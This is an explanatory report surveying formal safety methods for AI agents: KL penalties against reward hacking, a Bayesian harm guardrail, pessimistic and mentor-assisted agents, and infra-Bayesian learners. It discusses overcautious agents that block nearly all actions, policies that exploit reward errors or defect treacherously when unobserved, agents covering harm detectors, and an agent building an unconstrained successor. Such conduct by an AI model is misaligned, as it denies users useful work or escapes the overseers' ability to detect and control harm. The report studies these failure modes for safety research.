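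The experiment supports the claim that a predictive model assigns some probability to simple, unhelpful behaviour and that RL can find and amplify it. It does not confirm the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian mixture and no unprecedented event triggered the change. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward, so the experiment does not test their claim that near-optimal policies have short descriptions.

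### Later tests of KL penalties

More recent experiments have tested whether KL penalties prevent reward hacking, where a policy exploits errors in its reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score well with a 14-billion-parameter judge model, and checked the results with a stronger model. They tried no penalty and four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1, and reward hacking was similar in every case. This is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' warning, but the cause could be different, since the experiment did not measure how far the policy had moved from the behavior of the people the base model imitated.

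*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a method that steers training towards regions where the reward is more accurate outperformed a KL penalty across several language-model experiments. Periodically resetting the reference policy also led to regions with more accurate rewards. In Bayesian terms, though, each reset turns the current posterior into the new prior, so the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original base policy.

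Real training may not follow the Bayesian formula. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted certain wrong answers as well as the right ones. The formula predicts that wrong answers would keep their original share of the accepted answers, about 13%. At one learning rate, that share rose by an average of 60 percentage points when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, but fell in all ten runs when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. The problems shared the network's parameters, so rewarding an answer to one problem made it more likely on the others, and rejecting it made it less likely there. A low weight on bad behaviour in the base policy therefore does not guarantee a low weight after training, even relative to equally rewarded behaviour.

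### Limits on useful behaviour

Even a perfect constraint to human behaviour could limit what an AI can achieve. In the comments on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objects that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another replies that a system able to extend its idea of reward to a new situation can probably extend its idea of normal behaviour too. A third thinks the idea of reward extends further than the idea of normal behaviour, because someone can recognise a cure for malaria without recognising the steps towards it as things they might do. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit superhuman performance, and aim for systems that are "decently" superhuman without being catastrophic.

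One commenter compares the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. The commenter suggests checking that behaviour looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. If the same imitator set the standard at every scale, the extra checks would add nothing without a tighter limit, because summarising two distributions cannot increase their KL divergence. A separate model of summaries could help if it were better at ruling out things people never do. If trained on summaries of real lessons, it might give a silent teacher much less probability than Mixtral did, though it would still have to give some probability to behaviour it had never seen.

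## A harm guardrail that checks the most cautious plausible theory

Keeping an agent close to what people would do can rule out useful actions along with harmful ones. A guardrail is a separate check that lets the agent propose any action and blocks only those too likely to do harm. Nobody knows the true probability of harm, so the guardrail needs an upper bound on it. Bengio and colleagues derive such bounds from a prior over theories of the world in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Each theory gives a probability of harm for any action in any context, and the guardrail rejects an action if its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold C.

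The paper compares theories that fit the data equally well to a committee with one member who is right. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Using the committee's highest estimate of harm is safer, because it is at least as high as the right member's. But real theories are not equally plausible, and almost any action looks disastrous under some far-fetched theory, so the guardrail needs a rule for how implausible a theory must be to be left out.

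### The bound for identically distributed data

The simplest rule applies when the data points are independent draws from one distribution, and it needs the same conditions as the consistency theorem for countable classes. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm it assigns to the proposed action, and uses the theory with the largest product. After some finite time, that theory's probability of harm is always at least as high as the true probability.

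The proof is short. Let p and h be the posterior weight and harm probability of the chosen theory, and p\* and h\* those of the truth. Consistency means that the truth eventually has the largest weight, and then

p\*h ≥ ph ≥ p\*h\*

The first step holds because p\* is the largest weight, and the second because the chosen theory has the largest product. Dividing by p\* gives h ≥ h\*.

Before that time, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 10% and gives an action a 50% chance of harm, for a product of 0.05. A rival theory with a weight of 90% and a 6% chance of harm has a larger product, 0.054, so the guardrail uses the rival's estimate of 6%.

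The theorem does not establish how long this can last. The hypothesis in the earlier example puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million per trial when it is really one in a thousand. If that hypothesis starts out more probable than the true one and agrees with it on everything else, it will remain more probable at least until a disaster happens, because every trial without one slightly raises its probability relative to the true hypothesis.

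The data an agent collects as it acts is also rarely identically distributed, because its actions depend on what it has learned so far.

### A lower limit on the truth's posterior weight

Bengio and colleagues rely on the lower limit mentioned at the start, which holds for any kind of data, including data that depends on the agent's own choices. If the true theory has prior weight w, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior weight never falls below δw.

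To derive this, let p be the truth's current weight and consider W = 1/p, which rises when the truth loses weight. After an observation z, Bayes's rule gives the new value

W′ = Σ pⱼPⱼ(z) / (p P\*(z))

where the sum runs over all theories, pⱼ is the weight of theory j, Pⱼ(z) is the probability it gave to z, and P\*(z) is the probability under the truth. To find the average of W′, we multiply by P\*(z), the real chance of seeing z, and add up over all possible observations. P\*(z) cancels. Each theory's probabilities sum to 1, and so do the weights, which leaves 1/p. The average of W′ is therefore W. (It is lower if some rival expects observations that are impossible under the truth, since those never occur.)

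For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the prior gives 10% to this theory and 90% to the theory that the coin is fair. W starts at 10. Heads lowers it to 8.5 and tails raises it to 12.25, so its expected value after one flip is 0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 12.25 = 10.

An inequality Jean Ville published in 1939 extends this to all times at once. If a non-negative quantity never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. W starts at 1/w, so with probability at least 1 − δ it stays below 1/(δw), and the truth's posterior weight stays above δw. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever rising by a factor of 1/δ, an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it at that point. *Fully General Online Imitation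 Learning* had already used the same argument for a prior over policies.

No better limit holds in general. Suppose the first observation is certain under a rival theory but has only a 1% chance under the true one, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a thousand, there is a 1% chance that its posterior probability drops to about one in 100,000 and stays there.

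### The plausible set

The guardrail uses this limit to decide which theories to consult. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and chooses a number α between 0 and 1. A theory belongs to the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail's estimate is the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives. In this example, five theories assess one action:

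| Rank | Posterior weight | Weight as a share of the total so far | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 33% | 1% |
| 3 | 6% | 6.3% | 20% |
| 4 | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| 5 | 1% | 1% | 90% |

With α = 0.1, only the top two theories are in the set, and the estimate is 1%. Lowering α to 0.05 adds the third theory and raises the estimate to 20%. At α = 0.005, all five are in the set, and the estimate is 90%. The average over the posterior is about 2.5%.

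The guarantee requires α to be below δw, so the truth's weight is more than α whenever it is at least δw. The truth is then in the set, because the combined weight in the rule is never more than 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the truth is in the set at every step, so the guardrail's estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action the agent could propose.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no plausible set. This bound is the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, divided by δw. It is easier to compute but often useless. In the example, the largest product is 0.012, from the third theory. If δw is 0.00005, the bound is 240, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

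### How small α has to be

Suppose a designer accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails (δ = 0.05) and gives 1,024 theories equal prior weight. Then w is 1/1,024, and α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

This is less demanding than it looks. The ratio of a theory's posterior to its prior equals the probability the theory assigned to the data divided by the probability the Bayes mixture assigned to the data. With α just below the limit, a false theory leaves the set roughly when the mixture has assigned the data 20 times the probability the theory did, which is a little over four bits of evidence.

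A very broad prior requires a much smaller α. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio suggests allowing computer programs of any size and giving a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, as in the universal prior. If the true theory takes 100 bits, its prior weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With δ = 0.01, α must then be below about 8 × 10⁻³³.

The plausible set can then be too large to search. If the leading theory had half the posterior weight, the other half could be spread over 6 × 10³¹ theories that all qualify. False theories also become very hard to remove. A false theory that takes only 10 bits to describe stays in the set until the data are about 10²⁹ times as probable under the mixture as under that theory.

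Data cannot remove some of the other theories. Suppose the truth has nearly all the posterior weight, and another theory matches its predictions about everything so far but also predicts that the next action will cause a disaster. If the addition takes k bits to describe, this theory's weight is 2⁻ᵏ times the truth's, whatever the past data. It stays in the set for any k up to 106. Thirteen characters of plain text take 104 bits, so the set can include theories predicting a great many imagined disasters, and the guardrail may block nearly everything.

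Hypotheses that switch after an unprecedented event, which could let an agent misbehave in the previous section, here stop it from acting. This is safer but not much more useful. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which also appears as an idea in work on agents that plan for the worst plausible world.

The designer also has to guess the description length of a theory that nobody knows. If the true theory takes 107 bits instead of 100, its prior weight is 128 times smaller, and the same α gives an upper bound of 1.28 on the probability of failure, which guarantees nothing. Changing the programming language can easily add seven bits. That would add at most seven bits to a predictor's total log loss, but here it removes the safety guarantee.

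No theorem gives the value of w, so in practice a designer has to guess at α by judging how complicated the truth might be.

### The exploding bandit

The paper's experiment uses a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms, each with its own distribution of rewards. There are 10 arms, and each arm has or lacks each of 10 features. A hidden list specifies which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and actual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, few enough for exact Bayesian calculation, and the agent starts with equal weight on each.

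If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends in a death. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues intended this to mimic cases where a user's aim, such as profit, conflicts with safety. The agent favours arms with higher expected rewards. An episode lasts up to 25 steps but ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

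The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with several values of the rejection threshold C and compared four guardrails:

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true theory's probability | Almost no deaths when C is small enough, many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior average | The average over all theories | No deaths when C is small, frequent deaths and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail when C is larger |
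| Largest product | The probability under the theory chosen by the rule for identically distributed data | Very cautious, like the plausible set with a low α |
| Plausible set | The highest probability in the set | Depends strongly on α |

When α was close to 1, the plausible-set guardrail rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. Reward rose with α up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the highest values of α reduced it because so many episodes ended early. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

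The guardrail that uses the true probability of harm still allowed many deaths at C = 0.1 because the threshold applies to each action separately. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps would be 93%. To keep the total risk for an episode at 1%, C would have to be about 0.0004. Even a perfect estimate of harm therefore protects an agent only if the threshold accounts for how many actions the agent will take.

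The experiment gives little reason to prefer the plausible set to the posterior average, but its setup favoured the average. The researchers drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. When the prior is exactly correct, the posterior average is right on average over many episodes, so the prior contains no error for the plausible set to guard against. A fairer test would give the agent a prior that puts too little weight on the truth.

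Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm, this time with an agent that chose arms at random and with no rejections or deaths. For 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.001. For larger α, the actual frequency was far higher than the guarantee, but mainly because of arms that were not very dangerous. For arms with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. A designer who raised α because the bound seemed to hold in practice could therefore lose protection against the more dangerous actions.

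### Actual harm and recorded harm

In the bandit, the agent always learns whether an explosion happened. In most real settings, it would rely on some record of harm, such as a sensor reading or a person's report. As the opening section noted, data cannot separate actual harm from recorded harm while the record is accurate.

Suppose a chemical plant has a leak detector, and there are two theories, one about leaks and one about detected leaks. The prior favours the second by 4 to 1. As long as the detector works, both theories give every reading the same probability, so the odds are still 4 to 1 after a million readings.

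The theories disagree about actions such as covering the detector and then opening a valve. Suppose the leak theory gives this action a 90% chance of harm, while the detector theory gives it 1% because a covered detector would show nothing. The posterior average is about 19%, so a guardrail with a 20% threshold would allow the action if it used this average. For any α up to 0.2, the plausible set contains both theories, so the most cautious estimate is 90% and the guardrail blocks the action, giving protection that averaging does not.

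The protection can disappear if the detector fails without tampering. Suppose the leak theory assigns a 1% chance to the detector staying silent during a certain leak, and the detector theory correctly predicts silence. One such failure raises the odds against the leak theory from 4:1 to 400:1. A second raises them to 40,000:1, which removes the leak theory from the set when α = 0.001.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the system's data consists of readings and the detector theory is the one that describes how readings arise. The detector theory therefore counts as the true theory in the theorem, although it is the wrong one from a human point of view, and the bound covers only recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues propose treating tampering itself as harm. As α approaches 0, the probability that both theories stay in the set for as long as the recording works approaches 1, so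 the guardrail could block the first act of tampering each time one becomes possible. But the guardrail can block only what the agent proposes, so it cannot stop detectors from breaking by themselves.

### Can anyone check realizability?

All these bounds assume realizability, meaning that the class contains the true theory. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online commentary on the paper, argues that this assumption makes the guarantee circular. Checking it would mean verifying that one of the system's theories models the world correctly in every detail relevant to harm. For a system that works in many open-ended domains, the commentary argues, doing so is the same safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. It adds that the bound offers "no graceful degradation" if the assumption fails. It does not present this as a refutation, and describes realizability as the area for further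 work.

The objection is right about any class small enough to search. It is weaker against the class of all programs, because we know without inspecting the world that this class contains the truth if the truth is computable. But this breadth pushes α down to 10⁻³² or lower. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024) describes its results as assuming a sufficiently broad prior, but that description omits the effect of breadth on α. A designer can have an easily defended assumption or a plausible set small enough to use, but nobody has yet shown how to get both.

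The claim about degradation needs qualification for identically distributed data, because the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth and the harm bound applies to those theories' predictions. But the closest theory may be badly wrong about harm, as in the example of the coin and the disaster.

The posterior may also never settle. In the paper's example, the coin is fair but the prior is split between two theories, say that heads comes up 60% of the time and that it comes up 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, an excess of 100 heads or tails is typical, which makes the odds about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for one of the theories. The system keeps switching forever between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. If only one of them predicts harm, a guardrail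 with an ordinary α would alternate between blocking an action and allowing it.

The guardrail's estimate can be safe even if the set lacks the true theory, as long as one theory in the set gives a harm estimate at least as high as the true value. Bengio points out that including a false theory only makes the system too cautious, whereas missing a plausible one can make it confidently wrong about harm. Missing theories are hard to detect when a neural network proposes the candidates, because the network will almost never produce a theory for checking if it assigns that theory almost no probability.

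The paper suggests weakening the realizability assumption by using partial theories. People often decide against an action because they can explain one way it could go wrong, without a theory of the whole world. Bengio and colleagues hope for bounds that need only such partial explanations, so that the prior would not have to give weight to a single complete and correct model. This would answer much of the circularity objection, because engineers can test whether two chemicals react without testing a model of everything else. But the paper does not prove such a bound, and the guardrail would still miss any hazard that no partial theory covers.

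Bengio's earlier post sets a more modest standard. If the system has absorbed the theories in the scientific literature, it should predict any harm that a person could have predicted from a plausible theory among them. A description-length prior helps because a program can refer to a published theory by its place in the literature instead of spelling it out, which keeps the program short. Designers could test whether the system meets this standard by checking whether it recognises known hazards.

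However, the post sometimes treats the correct hypothesis as the best one people could conceive, and the theorem does not cover that case. The proof that W never rises on average works only because the probabilities in the denominator are the real chances of each observation. If the best human theory differs from the truth, those terms no longer cancel, and the theory's weight can fall to zero.

Even with a suitable prior, someone would have to build the system that does the inference. In a forum post about the paper by Bengio and colleagues, co-author Matt MacDermott wrote that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is probably the hard part and may require a way to get an AI system to report what it really knows about harm. He described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", not a formal proof of safety. According to the paper, approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating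 the posterior, and an agent might learn to exploit errors in a learned estimate of risk.

Later work in the same programme has moved away from the most cautious theory. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have the guardrail use the trained predictor's estimate of harm. They still require realizability, and they defend this requirement by pointing out how much natural language, mathematics and code can express.

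## Agents that plan for the worst plausible world

A guardrail can only block what an agent proposes, but an agent could apply the same caution to its own choices by picking the plan that does best under the least favourable plausible theory. Cohen and Hutter (2020) define such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Like AIXI, it receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and has a prior over environments, which they call world-models. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can also ask a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, to choose an action.

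### How the pessimistic agent chooses

At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a number β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value across those models is highest. Suppose it has three models and two plans:

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of the bold plan | Value of the cautious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
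| A | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.04 | 0 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.95, the agent keeps A and B, whose combined weight is 0.96, and ignores C. The bold plan's worst case is 0.7 and the cautious plan's is 0.6, so the agent chooses the bold plan. With β = 0.97, it also has to include C. The bold plan's worst case falls to 0, so the agent chooses the cautious plan. An agent that averaged over all three models would choose the bold plan, because its average is 0.85 and the cautious plan's is 0.60.

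To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It asks the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, such as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. With β = 0.97, its worst-case value is 0.5. If it draws world A and a mentor who would follow the bold plan, the result exceeds that value by 0.4, so the agent has a 20% chance of asking. It also asks whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

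The agent therefore needs two priors, one over worlds and one over the mentor's possible policies, and Cohen and Hutter assume realizability for both. If actual rewards also stay above some positive minimum, then with probability one the value of the agent's policy is eventually at least that of the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter do not say how long this takes.

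### Why it avoids unprecedented events

The main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened before, such as a particular kind of accident. The proof pairs the true world-model with a second model that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever, like the hell environments behind the dogmatic prior. Because their predictions match, the second model's weight stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's until E happens.

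As in the guardrail's proof, the truth's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight w, with probability at least 1 − δ. The twin's weight then never falls below cδw. The models that the agent leaves out have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so if 1 − β is below cδw, the agent always keeps the twin. Any plan that would immediately cause E then has a worst case of zero, and the agent either picks something else or asks the mentor. This gives

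Pr(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(cw)

The designers do not have to describe E, or even think of it, but the prior must include the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. Their result covers only events that a program can detect within similar limits.

This protection is more robust than a dogmatic prior's, which a single reward after a forbidden action could destroy. The pessimistic agent needs to give each threat only a tiny weight. If E happens and turns out to be harmless, the agent drops the twin for E but can keep the twins for other events.

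The mentor can still complete an event that the agent's actions led up to. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, but heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, which shows that it can outperform its mentor. An observer who tests whether the choices come from a fair coin will eventually become 99% certain that they do not, whatever β is. If β is high enough for the theorem to cover this event, the mentor will probably make the choice that brings the observer to 99% certainty. Trusting a mentor never to cause a disaster therefore means trusting the mentor in situations the agent has created.

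### Strange worst cases and the choice of β

The theorem can require β to be extremely close to 1. Suppose the truth has a prior weight of one in a thousand and the twin takes 20 more bits to describe, so that c is about one in a million. To keep the chance of failure below 5%, 1 − β must be about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the truth has a much larger weight by the time the agent takes over. This increases w but does not change c, because data from before E cannot distinguish the truth from its twin.

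At that setting, the agent is overcautious for the same reason as the guardrail. Once the truth has nearly all the posterior weight, the agent still keeps the twin for every unprecedented event that adds at most 34 bits, and it will not cause any of those events until the mentor has set a precedent. Cohen and Hutter cite Chris Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

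A lower β makes the agent less cautious, but its behaviour can then depend on small changes in the posterior. In the three-model example with β = 0.95, suppose B's weight falls from 0.06 to 0.049 and C's rises from 0.04 to 0.051. The agent now keeps A and C and ignores B, so a shift of about one percentage point switches it from the bold plan to the cautious one.

A strange hypothesis can also cause the agent to act. If β admits a model in which all rewards stop unless the agent immediately presses a certain button, every plan that leaves the button alone has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore presses it, unless another model in the set punishes pressing. A larger β would probably admit such a model, and the agent would then ask the mentor. Neither model would have much influence on an agent that averaged over its models. Moderate pessimism can therefore be more dangerous than none,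 and it could leave the agent open to manipulative hypotheses.

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only when its class of models is very simple. They present the agent as an ideal that practical systems might approximate.

### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar safety result without a set of plausible models. Their agent averages over a universal prior, as AIXI does. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. An agent that has come to expect high rewards therefore has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. If the best value it can expect drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times so the agent can learn from them.

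If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. This reaches −1 when p is 2/(L + 1), so with L at one million, a chance of about two in a million is enough to make the agent bring in a mentor. The universal prior always includes short programs in which an unprecedented event triggers this penalty. Ebtekar and Cohen use this to prove that if an unprecedented event E takes K bits to describe and L is at least 2^(K + C), the agent never causes E before a mentor does. The constant C depends on the choice of universal machine.

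The safety proof requires the prior to contain the threats, but it holds whatever the true environment is, so it does not assume realizability. The prior weight on the true environment affects only how well the agent performs and how often it needs help. This is unusual among the safety guarantees in this report that rest on a prior over worlds, and it is possible because the breadth of the universal prior makes the agent cautious.

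The agent relies heavily on mentors. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the designers need, and the bound on how often the safety rule brings in a mentor grows in proportion to L. If L is one million, the discount factor is 0.99 and the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, that bound is about 7 billion steps. The random takeovers add to this. On the schedule in the theorem, mentors would be in control about 70% of the time around step one million and about 4% of the time around step one trillion. In return, the agent does nearly as well as the best mentor at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, whereas the 2020 result included no rate.

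Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent cannot be computed, that it avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones, and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The same kind of caution can repair the Bayesian imitator that failed as a base policy for reinforcement learning. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give the imitator a prior over policies that a human demonstrator might be following. The imitator selects a set of plausible policies using the α-based rule later used in the harm guardrail. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any policy in the set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the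 imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead.

Suppose two policies are plausible. One turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, and the other turns each way half the time. The imitator turns left with probability 50%, turns right with probability 30%, and asks with probability 20%.

Taking the minimum avoids the problem with the engineer who never deletes backups, because the minimum probability of deletion is zero if the engineer's true policy is in the plausible set. Policies that match the engineer until an unprecedented event and then switch can raise the average that an ordinary Bayesian imitator uses, but they cannot raise the minimum. When the event comes and the plausible policies disagree, the imitator becomes more likely to ask what to do, and the answer is evidence against the policies that were wrong. Cohen and colleagues sum up this alternative to ordinary KL regularisation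 as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The guarantees again assume realizability and, as with the guardrail, an α well below the true policy's prior weight w. If this policy stays in the plausible set and the world responds to an action the same way whoever takes it, the paper bounds KL(imitator‖demonstrator), the divergence that ordinary imitation training does not keep small. Events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, although the bound on their probability shrinks slowly.

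The paper tests the imitator on an imaginary travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. There are 531,441 possible policies, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, or on about 4% of the occasions when a client wanted a restaurant, and no client left. The theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over all steps to at most a constant divided by α³w. With a uniform prior, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ here, which is far too loose to explain why the imitator needed so little help.

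How much help a realistic imitator would need depends on the prior weight of harmful policies. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), michaelcohen's forum post about the paper, Christiano describes a case with one correct policy and many treacherous ones. The treacherous policies all make the same catastrophic prediction at one point in a long series of decisions, and nobody knows in advance which point. Cohen replies that ruling out N wrong policies could take N steps if each errs at a different step, but he finds this implausible in the real world. Christiano thinks the treacherous policies could plausibly outweigh the correct one by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, since a difference of 100 bits would be unsurprising if a full model of a person takes a trillion bits. The imitator might then have to ask an impossible number of questions.

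Cohen expects the correct policy to be shorter than a treacherous one, and Christiano doubts it, for the same reasons as in the dispute over the universal prior. Cohen also suggests that treacherous policies would defect at the same important moments, so one question could expose many of them. But a competent treacherous policy would avoid defecting when the imitator was likely to ask. Neither has a way to measure the ratio, but it affects how many questions the imitator asks more directly than it affects safety. If α is small enough, a bad ratio mainly means that the imitator keeps asking.

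### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

The imitator and the 2020 agent both need a hypothesis that is fully correct. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) argues that no agent can have such a hypothesis about the real world, which contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as an attempt to avoid this requirement.

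It replaces the single probability distribution in each hypothesis with a credal set, a closed set of distributions that also contains every mixture of its members. Credal sets come from the older field of imprecise probability. A hypothesis can then give exact probabilities for what it covers and leave the rest open. The agent judges a plan by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set. It can still have an ordinary prior over several such hypotheses and learn which fit, so it assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open.

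Gelb illustrates this with a betting game. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor called Omega picks one to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10, and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance on either question, so he bets, expecting to gain 5 cents. But Omega can predict both the answers and Bob's bets, and it asks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average.

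Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a hypothesis that allows Omega's choice of questions to depend on the answers in any way. Every bet then has a negative worst case, so she declines. Bob would also decline if his prior gave enough weight to an Omega that picks questions against him, but his hypothesis, unlike Ingrid's, would have to specify how Omega chooses.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, turn this idea into a learning guarantee. They give the example of a household robot that can predict objects fairly well with fixed probabilities, but can only narrow down what people might do. Each hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a, and in every round the environment may pick any distribution from the set, even one that depends on what the robot did before. The robot's regret over T rounds is

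T · maxₐ min E[r] − (expected total reward)

where the minimum is over the distributions in M(a), for a true hypothesis M. For suitable classes of hypotheses, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average reward approaches the best amount that the true hypothesis can guarantee. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, had earlier proved a bound of this kind for a narrower class.

The realizability assumption is still needed but is much weaker, because a hypothesis counts as true if the world's behaviour always stays within its credal sets. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the guarantee then applies to the most favourable of them. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward. Designers therefore need a true hypothesis that is narrow enough to give a useful guarantee. Such a hypothesis is easier to find than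 a complete theory and resembles the partial explanations that Bengio and colleagues hope to use in a guardrail, but designers must still specify something true about the world in advance.

The regret bounds also assume that a hypothesis guarantees the same thing in every round, whatever the agent has done before. This rules out traps, which are actions that do irreversible harm. The assumption matters because these learners explore. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes an algorithm that starts with a small set of outcomes it considers possible, picks the action with the best worst case within that set, and enlarges the set when the results fall outside it. Such a learner assumes the worst outcome that a hypothesis allows, but it is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, so it may try a harmful action to find out.

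When mistakes are irreversible, a mentor can again do the dangerous exploring. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a guarantee of high reward for an agent that can ask for help in such environments. It notes that a 2019 method by Kosoy can reach optimal reward in the long run if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But according to the paper, that method needs a Bayesian posterior that is intractable without strong assumptions.

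Computation is a problem for infra-Bayesian learners too. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case in which each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. Its regret grows roughly as √T. They also proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them unless P = NP.

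### A trap that the prior underrates

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a two-armed bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned none and planned for the worse of the two cases, but it used an ordinary prior for which arm was better.

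| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In safe worlds, the agent's median regret was 39.6. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret on average, so this equals about 99 wrong pulls, compared with one for the Bayesian. Because the agent avoided the better arm, it never collected the evidence that the arm was harmless.

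Aryal and colleagues present infra-Bayesianism as a remedy for cases where the truth is missing from the agent's hypotheses, but this experiment does not test such a case. Every agent's hypotheses included both kinds of world, and the misled Bayesian gave the risky one too little weight. The infra-Bayesian agent was protected because its designers had already anticipated the risky world.

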